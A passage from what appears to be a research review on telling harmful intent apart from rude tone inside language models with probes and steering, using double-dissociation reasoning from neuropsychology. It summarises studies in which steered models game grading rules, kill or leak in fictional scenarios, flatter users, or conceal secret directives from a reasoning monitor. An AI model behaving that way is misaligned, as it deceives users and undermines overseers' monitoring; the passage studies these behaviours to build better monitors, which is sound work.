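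Automatic rewriting can change the content of a text as well as its style. Devbunova used a language model to turn chat requests into exam questions, and the model sometimes added an answer. The usual probe misclassified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites before Devbunova removed these answers and 94–95% afterwards, so the answers had hidden much of the probe's failure. A model that makes a helpful reply ruder or more profane might similarly drop a caveat or add bad advice, so a person should compare each rewrite with the original.

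The words that make a command harmful also need balancing. In the backup example, "2026" appears in the command only when the agent does harm, so a probe could succeed by detecting that number. The researcher should add a reversed request in which ransomware has infected this year's backups and the owner wants to keep last year's. Deleting 2026 is then helpful and deleting 2025 is harmful.

Each cell needs several phrasings for the same reason. If every rude reply opens with "What a damn mess", *T* may be a direction for the word "damn". Other rude openings could be curt, sarcastic or contemptuous without swearing, and courteous ones could range from formal to chatty.

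Prompts that are really hostile can easily spoil the rude benign cell. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), a study of how politeness affects language models, limited its rude prompts to realistic everyday rudeness, and human annotators removed slurs, attacks on people's identity and requests for harmful content. The same screening would suit this cell.

### Checking the texts

A writer's labels show only what the writer intended, so other people should rate the finished texts, with separate scores for tone and intent. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) notes that "hostility" toward an AI can mean insulting it, manipulating it into misbehaving, or asking it for harmful content. A single hostility score would favour one of these. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) has a better rule for tone. Under its rubric, the judge rates how polite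 a request would sound to a typical recipient, from −2 to +2, and ignores the writer's intent.

Instructions may not be enough, given how strongly an actress's mimicry swayed people's judgments of her honesty, so it is safer to hide the irrelevant part of the text. For the backup replies, tone raters would see the opening sentence without the command, and intent raters would see the request, the list of files and the command without the opening sentence. The ratings should show that rude harmful replies are no ruder than rude benign ones, and that courteous harmful replies are as harmful as rude harmful ones.

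The next check is to compare the activation probe with a word-count baseline, a classifier that uses only which words a text contains and how often. If the baseline separates harmful from benign replies as well as the probe does, the probe has not been shown to detect anything beyond vocabulary. Both should be tested on phrasings absent from their training data, because otherwise they can succeed by memorising stock phrases.

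Alarming words have caused false positives in earlier harm probes. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detect malicious requests on innocent questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), and the probes flagged 40–80% of them. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared its probes with a baseline that used only the words in the prompt. The probes did clearly better on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set, where the probes flagged 29–42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

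Token position also affects how much tone a direction contains. The persona-vector recipe, which *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) also follows, averages over the whole response, so every swear word enters the average directly. In the backup replies, the harmful and benign versions are identical until the year in the command, so the intent effect is exactly zero before that point, while tone is present from the first word. Averaging over the whole reply would therefore dilute intent much more than tone.

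Reading the activations at "Done." avoids this, because the word is the same in all four replies and comes after the harm. But the model carries information forward from previous tokens, so the activations can still depend on the earlier wording, and a researcher still needs held-out phrasings.

### Splitting the "automated grader" vector

Researchers can confound two factors without noticing, even in short, carefully paired prompts. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes a vector built from 270 prompt pairs for Qwen3.6-27B. One prompt in each pair told the model that a script would check its answer, and the other told it that a human would evaluate it. Steering toward the script made the model more willing to kill a man in a fictional scenario and more inclined to exploit the way a task was graded.

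A reader commented that the prompts varied both who graded the answer and what the grader rewarded. The script checked whether the answer was correct, while the human judged how good it was. The commenter wrote the missing combinations for 48 tasks, so that the machine and the human each compared the answer with a reference in one version and rated its overall quality in another. The same formulas then gave an evaluator effect (machine minus human) and a criterion effect (correctness minus quality).

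The original "automated grader" vector had a cosine similarity of 0.757 with the criterion effect and 0.661 with the evaluator effect. The interaction was small, at 0.117. Projecting the vector onto the plane of the two effects kept 87% of its length. The vector therefore represented exact correctness about as much as it represented machines.

The commenter also found that the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.342 with a contrast between mechanical and warm writing styles, so it probably included some tone as well. Its similarity with a contrast between ruthless and ethical instructions was only 0.018, yet the vector made the model more willing to kill. A cosine similarity near zero with a direction labelled "ruthless" is therefore poor evidence that steering will be harmless.

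For the steering tests, the commenter removed each effect's projection onto the other. The table gives results for weak steering toward the human or quality end (−0.1) and then toward the machine or correctness end (+0.1). "Killing" and "leaking" are rates of misconduct in two fictional scenarios. The grading gap compares an answer's score under the stated grading rule with its general quality, so a large gap suggests the model is gaming the rule.

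| Vector | Killing | Leaking | Grading gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.54 → 0.88 | 0.72 → 0.88 | 13 → 23 |
| Evaluator only | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 12 → 23 |
| Criterion only | 0.56 → 0.78 | 0.50 → 0.92 | 18 → 15 |
| Random | 0.66 → 0.72 | 0.78 → 0.62 | 18 → 17 |

The two components appear to have different effects. The criterion component changed the rates of killing and leaking, while the evaluator component changed the grading gap. With steering three times as strong, the evaluator component still changed the gap much more (from 8 to 30) than the criterion component did (from 11 to 16), but both now substantially changed the rate of killing.

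At the higher strength, the random vector reduced leaking from 0.94 to 0.48, a larger change than the criterion component produced at the lower strength. It barely changed the grading gap, which went from 17 to 14. The link between the evaluator and gaming the grading rule is therefore fairly convincing, but the results for killing and leaking could partly reflect how easily any perturbation changes the model's behavior in those scenarios. A single random vector is also a weak control.

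The unsteered model's personality score for power-seeking was 19 on a scale from 0 to 100. Strong steering with the evaluator component raised it to 42, and the criterion component lowered it to 13. The original vector gave 33. Testing only the original vector would have shown a moderate increase, but not that its two components had opposite effects.

### Harm, or a poor fit with the role

Filling the missing cells can also change the explanation of an experiment. In *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026) gave secret instructions to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each system prompt gave the model an expert persona and a directive, and forbade it to mention its instructions. For each of 100 tasks, the directive had a harmless version, such as favouring low-fee index funds, and a harmful one, such as talking an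 investor out of diversifying.

Several models revealed the harmful directives more often than the harmless ones. In Qwen3-14B, the reasoning referred to the instructions or the ban in 43.4% of the harmful cases and 29.5% of the harmless ones. The harmful directives also clashed with the persona's expertise, while the harmless ones fitted it, so the difference can't be attributed to harm alone, and the design has the same flaw as comparing RH with CB.

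Shi and colleagues wrote the other two kinds. In one harmful directive that suits its role, a senior Python developer recommends storing passwords as plain text because it simplifies debugging. A separate monitoring model then read only the reasoning and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Independent judges rated each directive's harm and its fit with the role without knowing which cell it belonged to.

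| Directive | Suspicion, Qwen3-14B | Suspicion, GLM-5.1 | Rated harm | Rated fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, fits | 50.5 | 47.9 | 0.1 | 78.7 |
| Harmless, clashes | 71.3 | 76.5 | 8.9 | 51.2 |
| Harmful, fits | 68.0 | 77.7 | 22.7 | 58.3 |
| Harmful, clashes | 79.0 | 85.5 | 72.1 | 8.1 |

Applying the four-cell formulas to Qwen3-14B gives a harm effect of 12.6 points and a clash effect of 15.9. For GLM-5.1, they are 19.4 and 18.2. Going by the intended labels, the two effects are about equal in each model.

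Using the judges' ratings changes the explanation for suspicion from harm to conflict with the role. Shi and colleagues used regression to estimate the contribution of each rating while holding the other constant. An increase of one standard deviation in fit with the role lowered suspicion by 8.66 points. The same increase in harm raised it by 1.45 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

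The two analyses disagree because the new texts did not reach the intended levels of fit and harm. The harmful directives meant to fit the role scored only 58.3 for fit, compared with 78.7 for the harmless ones, so part of the apparent harm effect in the cell averages comes from poor fit. These directives were also much less harmful than the clashing ones, at 22.7 against 72.1, which made it harder for the regression to detect an effect of harm. Shi and colleagues treat the result as support for the conflict explanation rather than proof of it, which seems right.

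Harmful replies written in a courteous tone may have the same problem, because a writer who makes a harmful reply polite may also make it less harmful. The effect of intent would then look smaller in courteous replies, and a researcher could mistake this flaw in the writing for an interaction between intent and tone in the model. Researchers need separate ratings of harm to detect the problem.

### Sixty objects, eight phrasings and identical endings

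*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) comes closest to following all of these rules, although its intents are harmless. A user shares something they made and wants either recognition or criticism. One message begins, "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one." Its counterpart begins by asking for bluntness about the flaws. Both end identically, for example by presenting a birdhouse and mentioning that it works now.

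Kwon used 60 objects and eight phrasings of each intent, and recorded activations just before the model would reply. The probe was trained on seven pairs of phrasings and tested on the eighth. A word-count classifier trained and tested the same way scored 0.48, which is about chance. In Qwen2.5-3B, the activation probe scored 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24. Probes trained on shuffled labels never scored above 0.61 at these layers.

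A deliberately flawed version of the experiment shows why the held-out phrasings mattered. When Kwon used distinctive wording for each intent and held out no phrasings, the probe scored 1.00 at every layer, including layer 6. With the stricter test, accuracy started lower and rose with depth, which suggests that the model computes the intent over several layers.

The one remaining difference was that only the users who wanted criticism made a request. Kwon therefore wrote a version in which both users made a request, either to celebrate the work or to criticise it. The probe scored 0.90–1.00 across four models. The word-count baseline rose to 0.69, since people use different words to ask for praise and for criticism, so both versions were needed to rule out the presence of a request and word choice as explanations.

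Kwon also removed the stated wish, so the model had to infer it. A birthday present for the user's mother suggests a wish for appreciation, and a piece for a portfolio suggests a wish for scrutiny. The probe scored 0.87–0.95 across six models, compared with 0.65 for word counts. But a birthday present is also a warmer topic than a portfolio, so the probe might have been detecting warmth.

To check, Kwon crossed the two intents with warm and neutral contexts. The intent and warmth directions were nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities of 0.08–0.16. A probe trained on the warm messages identified intent in the neutral ones with 0.83 accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.50 for guessing. This is an early test similar to cross-tone transfer. The Llama result is weak because the probe was perfect within each context but lost most of its advantage over guessing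 when the warmth changed.

A direction that separates two intents well may still work poorly for steering. Without steering, Qwen2.5-3B respected the wish for recognition in 65% of its replies and offered unwanted feedback in the rest. Steering with the difference of means at layer 24, where the probe made no errors, did not help and tended to increase the unwanted feedback. Steering at layer 30 with the weights of a trained probe raised the 65% to 98%. Kwon changed both the layer and the method, so it is unclear which made the difference.

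The steering effect was also only slightly larger than the strongest effect from a random direction. Kwon steered 24 messages in each direction and counted how many more replies offered feedback when the steering pushed toward criticism. The difference was 14 replies for the intent direction and 13 for the most effective of 48 random directions. On a second model, the figures were 16 and 15. A researcher who had compared the intent direction with only one or two random ones would probably have greatly overestimated its specificity.

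## What a double dissociation can establish

Suppose a probe for harmful intent works well and rude wording barely affects it. The model may represent intent and tone separately, or rudeness may be a weak signal in those texts. Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when a brain injury impairs one ability and spares another. They look for a second case with the opposite pattern, and call the two cases together a double dissociation.

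### Patients with opposite impairments

In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber discussed evidence that damage to both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. If patients with this damage can still tell things apart by touch, the result is a single dissociation. It could mean that the temporal lobes serve sight and not touch, or that they serve both and sight is easier to disrupt. Teuber therefore also wanted to find patients with damage elsewhere who had trouble with touch and not with sight.

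Chater and Ganis (1991) give an everyday example in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*. People with poor stamina walk much better than they run, but only because running is harder. A broken leg impairs running but not throwing, while a broken arm impairs throwing but not running. Difficulty can't explain both patterns, because running would have to be harder than throwing in one case and easier in the other.

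*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes two patients whose impairments bore on the leading memory theory of the 1960s, which held that information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. HM, who had lost parts of both temporal lobes to surgery, could repeat six digits but could not form new long-term memories. His case was compatible with the theory, because forming long-term memories might also require something he had lost. KF, who had a head injury, could recall only the first of two digits, yet he formed new long-term memories normally. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice called KF's case "theoretically impossible" when he first heard about it. Together, the two cases favoured a theory with a separate route into long-term memory.

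Teuber wrote that a double dissociation was needed for "conclusive proof". Shallice showed in 1988 that a loosely defined one does not even rule out difficulty. Suppose a single system performs two tasks. Performance on task 1 holds up under mild damage and then collapses, while performance on task 2 declines steadily. Two patients might then have these invented scores:

| Patient | Damage | Task 1 | Task 2 |
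|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mild | 90 | 70 |
| B | Severe | 10 | 30 |

Damage to a single system can produce scores that look like a double dissociation. Patient A may do better on task 1 than on task 2, and patient B the reverse, even though B scores lower than A on both. Shallice's remedy is to compare the patients on each task instead of comparing the tasks within each patient. A double dissociation then requires A to beat B on one task and B to beat A on the other. A single system can't produce that result if more damage never improves performance.

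A double dissociation can pass even this stricter test and still have other explanations. Shallice's own example is two patients with different blind spots. One sees well at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other has the reverse problem. This is a perfect double dissociation, but it doesn't show that the brain has separate visual systems for 9 and 15 degrees. Davies therefore treats a double dissociation as ordinary scientific evidence, which makes some theories more likely than others without proving any.

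### Two tests for a language model

Cross-tone transfer applies this idea to probes. A researcher trains an intent probe only on courteous replies and tests it on rude ones, then trains a probe only on rude replies and tests it on courteous ones. Neuroscientists use the same kind of test on neural recordings and call it cross-condition generalization.

The intent effect *I* and the interaction *X* from the previous section predict when transfer will work. Among courteous replies, harm shifts the average activation by *I* − *X*, and a difference-of-means probe uses that as its direction. Among rude replies, harm shifts the average by *I* + *X*. The probe's score for the average rude harmful reply therefore exceeds its score for the average rude benign one by

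(*I* − *X*)·(*I* + *X*) = |*I*|² − |*X*|²

The probe transfers if the intent effect vector is longer than the interaction vector. If the interaction vector is longer, the probe scores the average harmful rude reply below the average harmless rude reply.

Training a probe on both tones at once is a weaker test than training it on one tone and testing it on the other. Suppose harm moves the activations for courteous replies in one direction and those for rude replies in another at right angles to it, with no shared direction for harm. A probe trained on both tones can use the sum of the two directions to separate harmful from benign replies in either tone. Testing across tones reveals that there is no shared direction, because *I* and *X* then have equal length and the formula gives zero.

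A probe can also transfer perfectly across tones while responding mostly to tone. In the first worked example of the previous section, the usual contrast scored the saboteur above the helper within each tone, but it scored the rude helper far above the courteous saboteur. Researchers should also check whether one threshold works for all four combinations of intent and tone. A double dissociation also requires a tone probe that passes the same tests across benign and harmful replies.

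The second version of the idea uses steering, and the ideal result looks like this:

| Direction added | Harmful conduct | Rudeness |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Changes | Stays the same |
| Tone | Stays the same | Changes |

The bottom row alone would be a single dissociation. Rudeness may be easier to change than sabotage, since one swear word can alter a rating, while sabotage requires a different action. A direction for general nastiness might then make replies ruder at a strength too low to affect sabotage. The top row counts against that explanation, because there sabotage changes and rudeness does not.

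### The argument and its weak points

The full argument for separate representation has four premises:

1. The texts vary intent and tone independently.
2. One direction follows intent in both tones.
3. Another direction follows tone in both benign and harmful replies.
4. The model uses both directions when it produces its output.

The conclusion is that the model represents intent and tone separately. Each premise can fail.

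Leftover word cues threaten premise 1. Cross-tone transfer rules out cues that occur in only one tone, but it can't rule out cues that both tones share. If every harmful command contains "2026", for example, a probe can learn that number from the courteous replies and recognise it in the rude ones. Reversed requests and held-out phrasings deal with many of the shared cues, and a word-count classifier should undergo the same transfer test as the probe. These checks can't rule out every cue, but a critic then has to suggest a specific one that they missed.

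Premises 2 and 3 depend on how the researcher measures intent and tone. If a judge already rates the rude replies at 98 out of 100 for rudeness, an intent direction that makes them ruder will appear to have no effect on rudeness. Starting with replies rated near the middle of the scale helps, as does testing several steering strengths.

A single score also isn't enough to show that harm and rudeness are detected separately. Suppose an alarm score rises by 2 when a reply is rude and by 1 when it is harmful, with no interaction. Two separate detectors could produce this pattern, but so could a single quantity, such as general badness, to which both properties contribute. Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, makes this point about additive effects and also about crossing interactions, which a single nonlinear process can produce. Henson recommends taking at least two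 measures and checking whether they change differently. This is one reason to report harm and rudeness separately instead of as one "alignment" score.

A nearly right angle between the intent and tone directions is weak evidence that the two are separate, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, an intent direction that was pure noise would also be nearly perpendicular to the tone direction. The cosine similarity of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, so about 95% of random pairs fall between −0.03 and 0.03.

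A low cosine between the intent and tone directions is informative once the researcher knows that each direction is reliable. One check is to estimate the intent direction twice, from separate halves of the requests. If the two estimates have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with each other and 0.02 with the tone direction, noise does not explain the 0.02. The main evidence for premises 2 and 3 should still be transfer, because a cosine can't show what either direction detects.

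Premise 4 fails when a probe can read a property that the model does not use. *Decoded but Unused* (2026) reports an example involving moral judgments. Its 100 dilemmas came from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, and each had one version that described the events sympathetically and one that condemned them. The study compared Gemma-3-4B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into a chat model.

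Probes distinguished the two framings in both models, with an accuracy of 0.92 before tuning and 0.97 after. The study then measured how much higher each model's logit was for "Yes" than for "No" as the verdict. Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes its word probabilities. Sympathetic framing raised this difference by 12.18 in the tuned model and by 0.04 in the original, a change indistinguishable from zero. The framing direction had a cosine similarity of 0.31 with the yes-minus-no direction in the tuned model, compared with 0.04 in the original at the same layer. Its similarity with neutral pairs such as "cat" and "dog" never exceeded 0.051 in the tuned model.

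The original model may still have used the framing for something else, such as predicting how the story would continue. It had not been trained to answer questions, so its preference between "Yes" and "No" may not have reflected a judgment. The result does show that a probe accuracy of 0.92 is compatible with no effect on the output researchers care about.

Steering alone doesn't fully establish that the model uses the information either, since a strong push might work through a route the model doesn't normally use. Removing or swapping information is a better test of what the model normally does. In the tuned model, the study copied layer-20 activations from the condemning version of a dilemma into a run on the sympathetic version. This moved the verdict 89% of the way to the condemning verdict, on average, while the reverse swap moved it 52% of the way. Removing four directions related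 to framing shrank the effect of framing by 82%, even though the study had first excluded the yes-minus-no direction from them. Removing four random directions shrank it by at most 23% in 20 attempts. Evidence of this kind for both intent and tone would support premise 4.

### Plotting one outcome against the other

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion may not follow. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can mimic a double dissociation. An invented steering experiment shows how:

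| Steering | Harmful replies | Rudeness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the intent direction | 5% | 10 |
| None | 40% | 10 |
| Add the tone direction | 40% | 60 |

A single variable could produce all the results in the table, even though each direction changes only its own outcome. Suppose the model has one relevant variable, nastiness, which the intent direction lowers and the tone direction raises. Lowering it from its normal level reduces only harm, because replies are already as polite as they can get. Raising it increases only rudeness, because harm is already at its maximum.

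State-trace analysis tests this explanation by plotting one outcome against the other. With harm on the horizontal axis and rudeness on the vertical, the points are (5, 10), (40, 10) and (40, 60). Neither outcome falls from one point to the next, so a single variable that raises both can produce all three points.

The experiment needs a fourth condition in which the researcher subtracts the intent direction and adds the tone direction at the same time. If the effects stay selective, the result is (5, 60), with less harm and more rudeness than no steering. Nastiness can't explain that combination. A hidden variable that lowers harm as it raises rudeness, like a scale from sly to blunt, could explain it, but not why both outcomes rise between (5, 10) and (40, 60).

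Dunn and Kirsner call this pattern a reversed association, in which two outcomes move together in one comparison and in opposite directions in another. They proposed it as a replacement for the double dissociation. Newell and Dunn (2008) later argued for wider use of state-trace analysis in psychology in *Dimensions in data*. The practical lesson for steering studies is to test the two directions together as well as separately.

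A reversed association rules out a single variable only if each outcome either always rises or always falls as that variable increases. *Beyond Existence*, by Kadlec and van Rooij, gives a simple counterexample. Let one quantity *p* control two processes, with efficiencies *p* and −*p*². If performance on one task depends on their sum, *p* − *p*², it rises from 0 to 0.25 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as *p* reaches 1. Performance on a second task that always improves with *p* will rise alongside the first until *p* reaches 0.5, then keep rising while the first falls. Language models contain many nonlinear steps, so this possibility is hard to dismiss.

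Ashby and Bamber (2022) argue in *State trace analysis* that the method can show how many quantities are varying, but almost nothing about how many systems a mind contains. They define a single system as one in which changing any internal setting affects both tasks or neither, and they prove that such a system can reproduce nearly any plot that several systems can produce.

Their construction applies easily to harm and rudeness. Imagine a model with one setting for nastiness, *n* = harm + rudeness, and another for slyness, *s* = harm − rudeness. Harm is then (*n* + *s*)/2 and rudeness is (*n* − *s*)/2. Changing either setting alone changes both outcomes, but adjusting both can produce any combination of harm and rudeness. The same ambiguity affects activation directions, since the usual contrast *I* + *T* and the opposed contrast *I* − *T* span the same plane as *I* and *T*.

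The exception in Ashby and Bamber's proof is a plot with a perfectly horizontal or vertical stretch, where one outcome changes while the other stays constant. The invented steering results have this form, but a real experiment would need a very large sample to distinguish no change in rudeness from a tiny one.

Simulations have produced misleading dissociations too. In *State-trace analysis* (2014), changing only the learning rate of a simple recurrent network, which processes sequences step by step, produced several separate curves on the plot. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and attributed them to the tails of a bell curve. Steering has a similar risk because, among enough random directions, some will by chance change harm more than rudeness and others will do the reverse. A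 convincing study would show that its chosen directions are more selective than a large set of random ones, especially since Kwon's best random direction nearly matched the intent direction.

Chater points out in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* that two tasks can dissociate even if their mechanisms overlap almost completely, because damage to the small parts they don't share is enough to produce the dissociation. Intent and tone could likewise share most of their processing in a model and still respond to different directions at one layer. Henson adds that the separation may have happened earlier in the network than where the researcher measures it.

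Some critics of neuropsychology also complain that researchers can exclude patients who don't fit their theory by calling them impure cases, and so assume the modules they hope to find. Choosing texts for a study of intent and tone carries the same risk. Researchers may have good reasons to leave out wounding insults and slurs, but each exclusion makes a clean dissociation more likely.

Despite these criticisms, selective results in all four conditions, with good controls, would show that intent and tone can vary independently inside a model and affect its output differently. These results would not establish the stronger claim that the model has one mechanism for each. A monitor needs only the weaker claim, because it can work as long as some direction scores intent correctly in every tone.

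### Rotating activations and changing their length

In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) claim a double dissociation in language models between a different pair of properties, the direction and the length (magnitude) of activation vectors. They tested whether the two serve different functions by changing activations in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, a small open model. They either rotated the activations at random without changing their length or changed their length without changing their direction.

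A large rotation would do more damage than a slight stretch, so Vardhan and Teja moved the activations the same distance in both cases. They then measured the model's loss on 281 sentences of ordinary text, where higher loss means worse next-token prediction. They also measured grammatical accuracy on 200 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", which is how often the model gave the correct sentence a higher probability. Accuracy was 89.5% before they moved the activations.

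| Change | Distance moved | Rise in loss | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 5 | 3.76 | 1.6 |
| Rotation | 10 | 7.06 | 12.4 |
| Rotation | 15 | 7.72 | 22.1 |
| Length | 5 | 0.70 | 20.4 |
| Length | 10 | 3.26 | 33.5 |
| Length | 15 | 4.60 | 36.0 |

At every distance, rotation raised the loss more and changes in length hurt grammar more. The results also pass the state-trace test. Within each kind of change, both sorts of damage grew with distance. But a rotation of 5 raised the loss more than a length change of 10 did, yet it lowered grammar accuracy by only 1.6 points, compared with 33.5 for the length change. The two kinds of change therefore can't be causing milder and more severe versions of the same damage.

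The meaning of the difference is less clear. The grammar test depends only on which of two sentences is more probable. Rotation might make both sentences less probable by similar amounts, which would raise the loss without changing their ranking. The dissociation would then have more to do with how the two tests work than with a special role for length in grammar. The matching is also only approximate, because the effects of a rotation grew faster through the model than those of a change in length. By the last layer, a rotation that began at a distance of 5 had moved the activations 124 units, while a change in length that began at the same distance had moved them 39.

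Vardhan and Teja then tried to undo the added loss at a distance of 5. They ran the model with altered activations but restored the original outputs of either its attention components or its LayerNorm steps, which rescale activations. Restoring attention undid 28.4% of the loss added by rotation and 15.2% of the loss added by length changes. Restoring LayerNorm undid 13.7% and 29.9%, respectively.

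The crossing pattern in these percentages partly reflects the choice of scale. Rotation added about 3.6 to the loss and length changes added only 0.68, so restoring LayerNorm removed a smaller percentage of the added loss after rotation but a larger amount (0.49, compared with 0.20 after length changes). Shallice's stricter comparison is a better test because it compares the two repairs within each kind of damage. Restoring attention removed more loss than restoring LayerNorm after rotation (1.03 compared with 0.49) and less after length changes (0.10 compared with 0.20), so the double dissociation still holds.

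The study also shows that a probe's accuracy can mislead about which information a model uses. A probe identified a word's part of speech with 81.6% accuracy from an activation's direction alone, compared with 29.7% from its length alone and 16.7% by guessing. Yet changing the length harmed grammar more than rotation did.

The pattern did not hold across models. In OPT-1.3B, rotations again raised the loss more than length changes did, but restoring attention now helped more after length changes. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which rescales its activations differently, small length changes raised the loss about five times as much as rotations did. A dissociation between intent and tone in one model would likewise be weak evidence about other models.

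### Factual and opinion sycophancy

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, used transfer to compare two kinds of sycophantic agreement. In the factual kind, a user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it, the user pushes back, and the assistant gives in. In the opinion kind, the assistant starts neutral about a strongly held view and then adopts it under similar pressure. Other researchers had already used steering to separate sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise.

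The team trained probes on 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations of each kind. The table gives AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sycophantic conversation scores higher than a non-sycophantic one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Training → test | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual → factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual → opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion → opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
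| Opinion → factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The probes lost little performance when transferred in Gemma but a great deal in Llama. The steering vectors showed the same pattern, with a cosine similarity between the factual and opinion vectors of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the two kinds similarly, while Llama represents them more separately.

The evidence for a shared representation in Gemma is stronger than the evidence for separate representations in Llama. A probe that transfers must have found something common to both sets of conversations, but one that fails to transfer might have found a different representation or learned a quirk of its training set. The team controlled for topic, length and the wording of the user's pushback, among other things, but acknowledges that subtle differences probably remain. For the same reason, an intent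 probe that failed to transfer from courteous to rude replies would not prove that the model represents courteous and rude harm differently.

The Llama results also show why training a probe on both kinds of sycophancy together is a weak test of whether the model has a single direction for both. A probe trained this way scored 0.92 on each kind, but the poor transfer suggests that it may have combined two directions.

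Steering produced a partial double dissociation in Llama. The table shows how many percentage points each vector could move the rate of each kind of sycophancy.

| Vector | Factual sycophancy | Opinion sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 22 | 19 |
| Opinion | 11 | 59 |

Each vector shifted its own kind of sycophancy more than the other vector did, so the result has the form Shallice recommended. But the factual vector was hardly selective, because it shifted opinion sycophancy almost as much as factual sycophancy. Baez and colleagues suspect that the weak results for factual sycophancy are due to incidental features of the data.

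Treating the two kinds of sycophancy separately still had a practical benefit. With one combined vector, the team could reduce factual sycophancy in Llama only to 11% and opinion sycophancy only to 14% without spoiling too many replies. Applying two vectors at separately chosen strengths lowered these rates to 9% and 7%. Some of that gain may come from having two strengths to adjust instead of one, and a comparison with two arbitrary vectors would show how much.

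## Probing studies: does a harm direction hold when the tone changes

As of December 2026, no published probing or steering study appears to cover all four combinations of an assistant's conduct (helpful or harmful) and tone (courteous or rude). For example, nobody seems to have trained a probe on courteous sabotage and courteous help, then tested it on rude versions of both. Kwon ran the closest test of cross-tone transfer, training a probe for a harmless kind of intent on warm messages and testing it on neutral ones.

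Parts of the design already exist. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) includes a system prompt that tells the assistant to mock the user but still provide the requested information, and a courteous counterpart. Replies to these prompts could fill the rude benign and courteous benign cells. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), a judge model gives each reply separate scores for helping with a harmful request and for harmless rudeness. But these scores rate finished text, so they don't show how a model represents either property.

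The evidence about probes therefore comes from studies that vary harm and ignore tone, or that cross harm with a factor other than tone. For each study, it helps to ask what results we would expect if the probe responded only to tone.

### A full crossing of two other factors

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) filled all four cells of a similar design, crossing the framing of a moral question with whether the action is acceptable. One framing cites a social rule, and the other asks about "the outcomes and effects on those involved". The training set had 180 examples in each cell.

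Shi trained one probe for the framing and another for the verdict. In Qwen2.5-7B, the framing probe's scores correlated at 0.90 with the framing and 0.03 with the verdict. The verdict probe's scores correlated at 0.86 with the verdict and 0.02 with the framing. The figures were similar for Llama and Mistral models, and Shi calls the pattern a double dissociation.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because Shi computed them on the 720 training examples. Each activation in this model has 3,584 entries, so a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of 720 texts, even a random one. Because the cells are equal in size, the two labels are uncorrelated, and a probe that closely fits one label will be nearly uncorrelated with the other.

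Both probes were also perfect on new examples built from the same templates, but on 32 hand-written items with new phrasings, the framing probe got only 19 right, three more than expected from guessing. A detector using hand-picked keywords got 24. Shi also left out each source of scenarios in turn and tested the framing probe on it. Accuracy was at least 0.90 on three sources and 0.517 on the fourth, where both kinds of question begin with the same words.

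A probe that had learned little more than the templates' wording would produce roughly these results. Removing the two directions also had almost no selective effect on the model's judgments, so the model may not depend on them to make those judgments.

### Motives in a neutral voice

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, controlled wording much more closely. They wrote four versions of each of 70 everyday events, changing only the sentence that gives the person's motive, which is duty, concern for others, self-interest or a wish to harm someone. The narrator has no reason to sound ruder in one version than in another, so the texts express harmful and benign intent in the same neutral tone, though the intent belongs to a character and not to the assistant.

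Wu and Shi trained a probe for each motive on Gemma 4 12B, an open model. They applied the probes to a story about Dr Bauer, who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. On the harmful-intent scale, 0 is the level of the training texts that state duty as the motive, and 1 is the level of those that state a wish to harm.

When the story gave no motive, the probe read 0.10 if Dr Bauer reported the fraud inside the clinic and 0.16 if he went to the authorities. Adding a sentence saying he wanted to harm his colleague raised the reading to between 0.90 and 1.01. A sentence that only gave him a reason for resentment raised it by 0.24, on a slightly different scale. To check that the probe wasn't just matching the word "harm", Wu and Shi also used a version in which he acted although he did *not* want to harm the colleague.

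If a probe responded only to tone, its output would not change in any of these cases, because the narrator's tone stays the same. So a probe can detect a harmful motive when nobody is being rude. But the valence of the content still changes with the motive, because a resentful doctor is a more unpleasant subject than a dutiful one.

A steering test suggests that the direction is not specific to harm. Wu and Shi steered the model along the difference between the harm texts and the duty texts until its ratings of Dr Bauer's wish to harm matched those of human readers. This raised the harm rating by 0.70 points on a six-point scale, but the self-interest rating rose by 0.83. Wu and Shi conclude that steering acted by valence, raising the ratings for both bad motives together. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rating for concern for others also rose, by 0.25, and a direction for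 general badness should have lowered it.

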